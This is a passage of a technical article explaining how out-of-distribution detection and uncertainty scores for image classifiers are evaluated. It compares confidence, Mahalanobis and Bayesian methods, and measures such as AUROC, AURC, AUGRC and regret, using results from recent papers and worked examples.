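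Unfamiliar inputs can look like clear cases because training rewards only the features that tell the known classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, reaching 95% test accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which relies on these features, had an AUROC of 0.537. A smaller network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, had nearly the same confidences on dogs as on trucks.

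The same paper tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets. With confidence as the score, the average FPR95 was 66.5%, so the detectors accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The average was also above 60% for entropy and for two scores based on the raw outputs. Larger models did better but still accepted many unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 was 83.2% for ResNet-18 and 56.2% for the largest transformer.

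Some of these apparent failures may be correct behavior. Li and colleagues single out the "striped" class of Textures, one of the three datasets, where every score did about as badly as guessing. That class includes the zebras that detectors are right to accept. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident answer there can be correct, like a confident "7" for a printed 7.

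The size of the problem also depends on the detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best detector for EVA02-L accepted only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants, another of the three datasets. To estimate how well any detector could do with a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest transformer's features, this classifier had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

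### Do ensembles and Bayesian methods solve this?

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that more familiar training data would make epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though it seems closer to what a detector needs, since a network lacks knowledge about such inputs. Suppose a Bayesian network could learn from an unlimited number of digits. Its distribution over weights would shrink to a single setting, so every draw of the weights would give the same prediction. The mutual information would then be zero for every input, including letters, which would still be unfamiliar.

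One experiment added a Bayesian last layer to a network already trained on ImageNet. The layer had to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and the distribution over its weights came from a Laplace approximation. As the number of training images grew, this distribution narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar data worsened until it was close to that of a layer with fixed weights.

The experiment is a favourable case for their argument, because a single linear layer has few weights and enough data can determine them all. A deep network can have many settings of its weights that agree on every digit but disagree on letters, and training on more digits would never rule any of them out. The argument therefore shows only that epistemic uncertainty can miss unfamiliar inputs. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiment, for example, several Bayesian networks detected letters much better than the deep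 ensemble.

Mutual information measures only how much the networks in an ensemble disagree about which digit to choose. If every network labels the letter I as a 1, the mutual information is close to zero, as it would be for a real 1.

Adding an "other" class addresses the right question, but the network needs suitable training examples for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

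### Why does plain confidence work at all?

Confidence usually detects unfamiliar data much better than chance, even though classifiers are not ordinarily trained to do this. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigated why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They found AUROCs from 75% to 99% for softmax scores across published tests, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't contradict these results, because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit.

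Part of their explanation is the arrangement of the last layer. Each class has a list of weights in that layer, which we can picture as an arrow. A class's raw output is large when the input's features point in the same direction as the class's arrow. Training tends to spread the arrows evenly, so that with K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is about −1/(K − 1). With three classes, the arrows are about 120 degrees apart. This leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low and unfamiliar inputs can fall.

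Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the arrows in different arrangements and training the rest of the network on three MNIST digits. The unfamiliar data were images of clothing:

| Arrangement of the last layer | Accuracy on digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Fixed, uneven ("sandwich") | 99.5% | 71.6% |
| Fixed, uneven ("stack") | 99.3% | 69.5% |
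| Fixed, uneven ("lopsided") | 99.2% | 73.6% |

The accuracies are almost the same, so the arrangement had a large effect on detection that a test on digits alone would have missed.

The other part is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and unfamiliar inputs rarely have these features at full strength or in the usual combinations. If the arrows are evenly spread and have length 1, and the input is equally unlike all the other classes, the confidence is approximately:

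confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + f))]

Here s is the strength of the features, meaning their length as an arrow, and f is their familiarity, the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the nearest class's arrow. With ten classes, a strength of 5 and a familiarity of 1 give a confidence of 0.97. Confidence falls to 0.70 if the familiarity drops to 0.5, and to 0.34 if the strength also halves to 2.5.

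*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* illustrates the filter with a network trained on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. Pearce and colleagues gave the network more than 100 million random patterns and looked at the five it classified most confidently as each digit. These patterns were all noisy, but they contained recognisable parts of the digit.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated why confidence sometimes fails to identify unfamiliar data. They trained networks on five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data each time, and compared entropy with a score based on how common an input's last-layer features were in training. The average AUROC was 88.4% for entropy and 92.6% for the feature-based score. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs landing in confident regions away from the training data, and to familiar inputs that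 are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to 100%, to unfamiliar inputs with the same features as familiar ones. This division assumes that they accurately estimated how common the features were.

Pearce and colleagues' results support part of Li and colleagues' case, since both papers identify overlapping features as a main obstacle. The two groups differ in how much success they expect despite it. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet had an average AUROC of 99.5% with entropy, but the tests were easy because the datasets (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves) look nothing like one another. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers unrelated datasets with little ambiguity, and that confidence may work less well elsewhere. They suggest treating the capture of epistemic uncertainty as a matter of degree,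 which fits both sets of results better than a yes or no.

### Is a uniform prediction the right ideal?

Cumulative entropy plots and MMC-out both count a uniform prediction as the ideal for unfamiliar data. One argument for this is that a uniform prediction is cautious, since it minimises the worst possible log loss when nothing favours one digit over another. Log loss is a common penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A uniform prediction over ten digits has a log loss of 2.303 whichever digit is correct. Any other prediction gives at least one digit a probability below 0.1, so its loss is higher if that digit is correct.

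Unfamiliar data often includes examples of classes the classifier already knows. A printed 7 comes from a different source than handwritten digits, but a classifier that gives it a uniform prediction has failed to recognise a 7. Li and colleagues point out that people usually want a classifier to cope with changes of this kind, such as scans from another hospital, rather than become unsure.

Training for uniform predictions can weaken this ability. Li and colleagues used a method called outlier exposure, which trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform predictions on a large set of other photographs. The network became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image, although not MNIST digits. But its accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinary network's on new images of the ten familiar classes, which either came from other collections or had added blur, noise and similar damage.

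For letters, no digit is correct, and the case for a uniform prediction depends on what the probabilities mean. The probability that an image shows a 7 is a product:

P(7) = P(digit) × P(7, given that it is a digit)

An ordinary classifier learns only the second factor, because every training image was a digit. For a letter shaped like a 7, this factor could reasonably be 0.9. If a separate detector puts the chance of a digit at 0.02, the probability of a 7 is 0.018, which would mislead no one. A uniform prediction would give the same warning without a separate detector, but it would discard the information that the letter looks like a 7, and it would be the same as the prediction for a digit too blurred to read. Near-uniform predictions are therefore most useful when the classifier's probabilities are the user's only warning.

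### Is the prediction likely to be wrong?

A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor mainly wants to catch wrong diagnoses, whatever caused them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) notes that papers on OOD detection usually give catching a classifier's errors as their purpose, but then test whether a score predicts that an input is OOD rather than whether it predicts that the classifier's label is wrong.

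The two aims conflict when the classifier mislabels a digit, because a user wants the score to flag the error but the OOD test counts that flag as a false alarm. They also conflict when the classifier correctly labels an unfamiliar input, such as the printed 7, because the OOD test counts a flag as correct even though there is no error to catch. It is also often unclear how different an image must be to count as OOD, whereas a label is either right or wrong.

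Jaeger and colleagues recommend the risk–coverage curve instead. The user accepts the most confident predictions and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

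In the example of the four digits and four letters, suppose the classifier mislabels the digit with a confidence of 0.60 and gets the other three right. Every label for a letter is wrong. Accepting the inputs one at a time, from the most confident down, gives:

| Last input accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit at 0.99 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter at 0.97 | 2/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
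| Digit at 0.95 | 3/8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Digit at 0.90 | 4/8 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Letter at 0.70 | 5/8 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Misclassified digit at 0.60 | 6/8 | 3 | 3/6 |
| Letter at 0.40 | 7/8 | 4 | 4/7 |
| Letter at 0.20 | 1 | 5 | 5/8 |

The average of the eight risks is 0.40. With the three correct predictions at the top, it would be 0.29, the best possible for this classifier. A random order would give 0.625 on average.

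Now suppose the classifier's confidence in its label for the misclassified digit rises from 0.60 to 0.98. The AUROC improves from 0.75 to 0.875 because this digit ranks above all four letters. But the AURC worsens from 0.40 to 0.47 because the wrong label would be among the first a user accepts. A detector chosen by its AUROC could therefore let through more mistakes.

When Jaeger and colleagues test with new classes, they leave out the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so that flagging them neither helps nor hurts a score. They keep these inputs in their other tests, which cover ordinary test data, corrupted images, and new varieties of known classes.

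In their comparison, FD-Shifts, no method from the literature beat plain confidence across the whole range of tests. Confidence, from one network or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was the best or close to the best on every test without new classes. The table compares confidence with the Mahalanobis detector for a vision transformer, using AURC multiplied by 1,000. Only values in the same row are comparable, because the share of unfamiliar images varies between rows.

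| Test data | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife-camera photographs | 86.1 | 188 |
| Wildlife-camera photographs, with new classes | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 456 | 470 |
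| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The Mahalanobis detector sometimes did best when the data contained new classes, but never otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods designed for OOD detection are useful for only a narrow range of changes in the data.

They also found that epistemic uncertainty had no particular advantage on new classes, although theory suggests it should. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with images of house numbers, the AURC (lower is better) was 453 with mutual information, the epistemic part, and 429 with expected entropy, the aleatoric part.

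Rounding high confidences to exactly 1 had a larger effect than many of the differences between methods. When Jaeger and colleagues computed the transformer's confidences on CIFAR-10 with the usual 32 bits, the AUROC for telling wrong labels from right ones was 85.9%. With 64 bits, it was 94.9%.

### A flaw in the area under the risk–coverage curve

A single confident mistake can account for most of the AURC. In the example, the letter at 0.97 is in the second row of the table. It adds 1/2 to the risk in that row, 1/3 in the next, and so on down to 1/8 in the last. Averaged over all eight rows, this comes to 0.21, more than half of the total AURC of 0.40. The letter at 0.20 adds only 0.016.

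Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, from the same research group, consider this weight excessive. They divide the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted, and call the new area the AUGRC. The letter at 0.97 then adds 7/64, or 0.11, and the letter at 0.20 still adds 0.016. The AUGRC is the probability that, of two random inputs, the first has a wrong label and a higher confidence than the second:

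AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

AUROC_f is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. The formula shows that a higher accuracy or a higher AUROC_f always improves the AUGRC, which isn't true of the AURC. On CIFAR-10, the AURC was better for one method than for another that had a higher accuracy and a higher AUROC_f. The more accurate method made 446 mistakes, and a few very confident ones accounted for its worse score. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabelled in the dataset.

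The choice of area also affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues reanalysed 13 scores, the top three changed on five of six datasets. The AUGRC is easier to interpret, but a user who worries mainly about confident mistakes may want a measure that gives those mistakes extra weight.

### Combining detection with accuracy

*OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition on the labels to AUROC's pairwise comparison, for models that can name new classes as well as known ones. Its measure is the probability that, for a random pair of one known and one new input, the new one ranks as more unfamiliar and both get the right label. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't depend on the proportion of new inputs.

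A digit classifier can't name letters, so its OpenworldAUC would be zero, but one can drop the requirement to name the letter and require only that the digit's label be right. In the example, the three correctly labelled digits receive higher confidence than the letter in 10 of the 16 digit-letter pairs, which gives a score of 0.625 instead of the AUROC of 0.75. Raising the misclassified digit's confidence to 0.98 increases the AUROC but doesn't change this score.

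Another approach is to use separate scores for unfamiliarity and for likely mistakes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if it passes a threshold on each. Their measure, DS-F1, combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct (precision) with the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

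In the example, the best confidence threshold accepts the four inputs with the highest confidence. Three of them are correctly labelled digits, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4. If a second score rejects the letter with confidence 0.97 but none of these digits, precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.86.

DS-F1 uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the test set, so two scores can never do worse than one. A user has to choose the thresholds beforehand, so they may not get this benefit. In the experiments, adding an OOD score to confidence helped considerably with far OOD data but very little with near OOD data.

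A combined measure can hide whether a low-confidence prediction is a mistake on a familiar image or a response to an unfamiliar one. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained classifiers on data with many wrong labels, using methods designed to tolerate them. With one method, DivideMix, the AUROC for telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones was about 71% after training on clean labels and about 50% after training on noisy ones, even though the number of mistakes had fallen. The distinction matters if a misclassified scan needs a second opinion and an unfamiliar one needs a different test, but not if the user would reject both.

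### Regret

The classifier's chance of being wrong is still not quite the same as what it doesn't know. A perfect classifier would also be wrong about half the time on a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore test uncertainty estimates against regret, the excess of a predictor's expected error on an input over that of the best possible predictor:

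regret = risk − aleatoric uncertainty

Risk here is the expected loss on one input, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part of it that even the best predictor can't avoid. Suppose that 60% of people read a scrawl as a 4 and 40% as a 9. With log loss, three predictions compare as follows:

| Image | Prediction | Risk | Aleatoric uncertainty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrawl | 0.6 for 4, 0.4 for 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
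| Scrawl | 0.9 for 4, 0.1 for 9 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Clear 4 | 0.9 for 4, 0.1 for 9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

To avoid errors, a user should reject the scrawl before the clear 4, even with the first prediction. But a user looking for what the classifier has yet to learn should reject the clear 4 first, because the first prediction for the scrawl cannot be improved. For a Bayesian predictor, mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is exactly the predictor's own estimate of its regret under log loss.

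Paplhám and colleagues show that each common test has a different ideal score:

- OOD detection calls for the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), which says how much more common an input is among OOD data than among ID data.
- Rejecting likely mistakes, also called selective prediction, calls for the risk.
- Finding reducible error calls for the regret.
- Active learning, in which one chooses the inputs most worth labelling, calls for the expected improvement of the retrained model over all inputs.

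The density ratio is the best OOD score because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects a larger share of the OOD inputs at any given false positive rate. The ratio depends on the particular OOD data but not on labels, a classifier or its errors.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how this dependence prevents any one score from being best for all unfamiliar data. ID inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs have mean 2 and the same spread. The logarithm of the ratio is 2x − 2, which increases with x, so x itself is the best score, with an AUROC of 0.921. A score that flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which are rare in the ID data, reaches only 0.855. But if the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, using x as the score would give an AUROC of 0.079, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, while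 the other score would still reach 0.855.

Selective prediction and the regret test turn out to be two ends of one range. If a user sets limits on both the average risk and the average regret of the accepted inputs, the best rule rejects inputs for which the following sum is large:

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × regret

The weight λ lies between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the sum is half the risk, and at 1 it is the regret.

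### Do the tests agree in practice?

The same methods could still do best under different ideal scores, so Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen of them, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation and SNGP. They used each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as its score. To calculate regret, they used data in which many people had labelled each item, and treated the spread of the labels as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC is a group of eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL has many people's guesses at the age of each face.

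The regret test works like a risk–coverage curve with regret in place of risk. The table gives the correlation between the ranking of the methods by regret and their ranking by each other test, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Dataset | Near OOD detection | Far OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
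| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

For DCIC, the median correlation was 0.21 with OOD detection, −0.06 with active learning and 0.81 with selective prediction. Random variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL, because repeating the regret test with a new random seed gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.92. Near and far OOD detection were also strongly correlated, at 0.92 on CIFAR-10H. So a method can be consistently good at detecting unfamiliar images but poor at identifying where its predictions could improve.

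These correlations are imprecise, though, because they are based on only fourteen methods. If the methods are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlations also depend on the choice of loss. With two other losses, those between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. There is good evidence that OOD detection can't stand in for regret, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

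The close agreement with selective prediction comes partly from the data. On most of these datasets, the inputs with the highest risk also had the highest regret, so the same scores identified both. The link weakened when Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of human labels, which made regret a smaller share of the risk. With this training, the correlation between the rankings by risk and by regret was only 0.25 on one set of tree photographs.

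Regret also has limits as a test. It requires several human labels per example, which most datasets lack. People may also disagree for reasons that better labelling would remove, such as haste or tiny images. The regret in these experiments includes error from the network's design and training as well as from a shortage of data. Paplhám and colleagues used one network architecture per dataset and three to five random seeds.

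Regret can't replace the OOD tests for inputs from unknown classes. Every digit label is wrong for a letter, so if the loss counts errors, every digit classifier does as well as the best possible one. Its regret is then zero, even if it is certain the letter is a 7.
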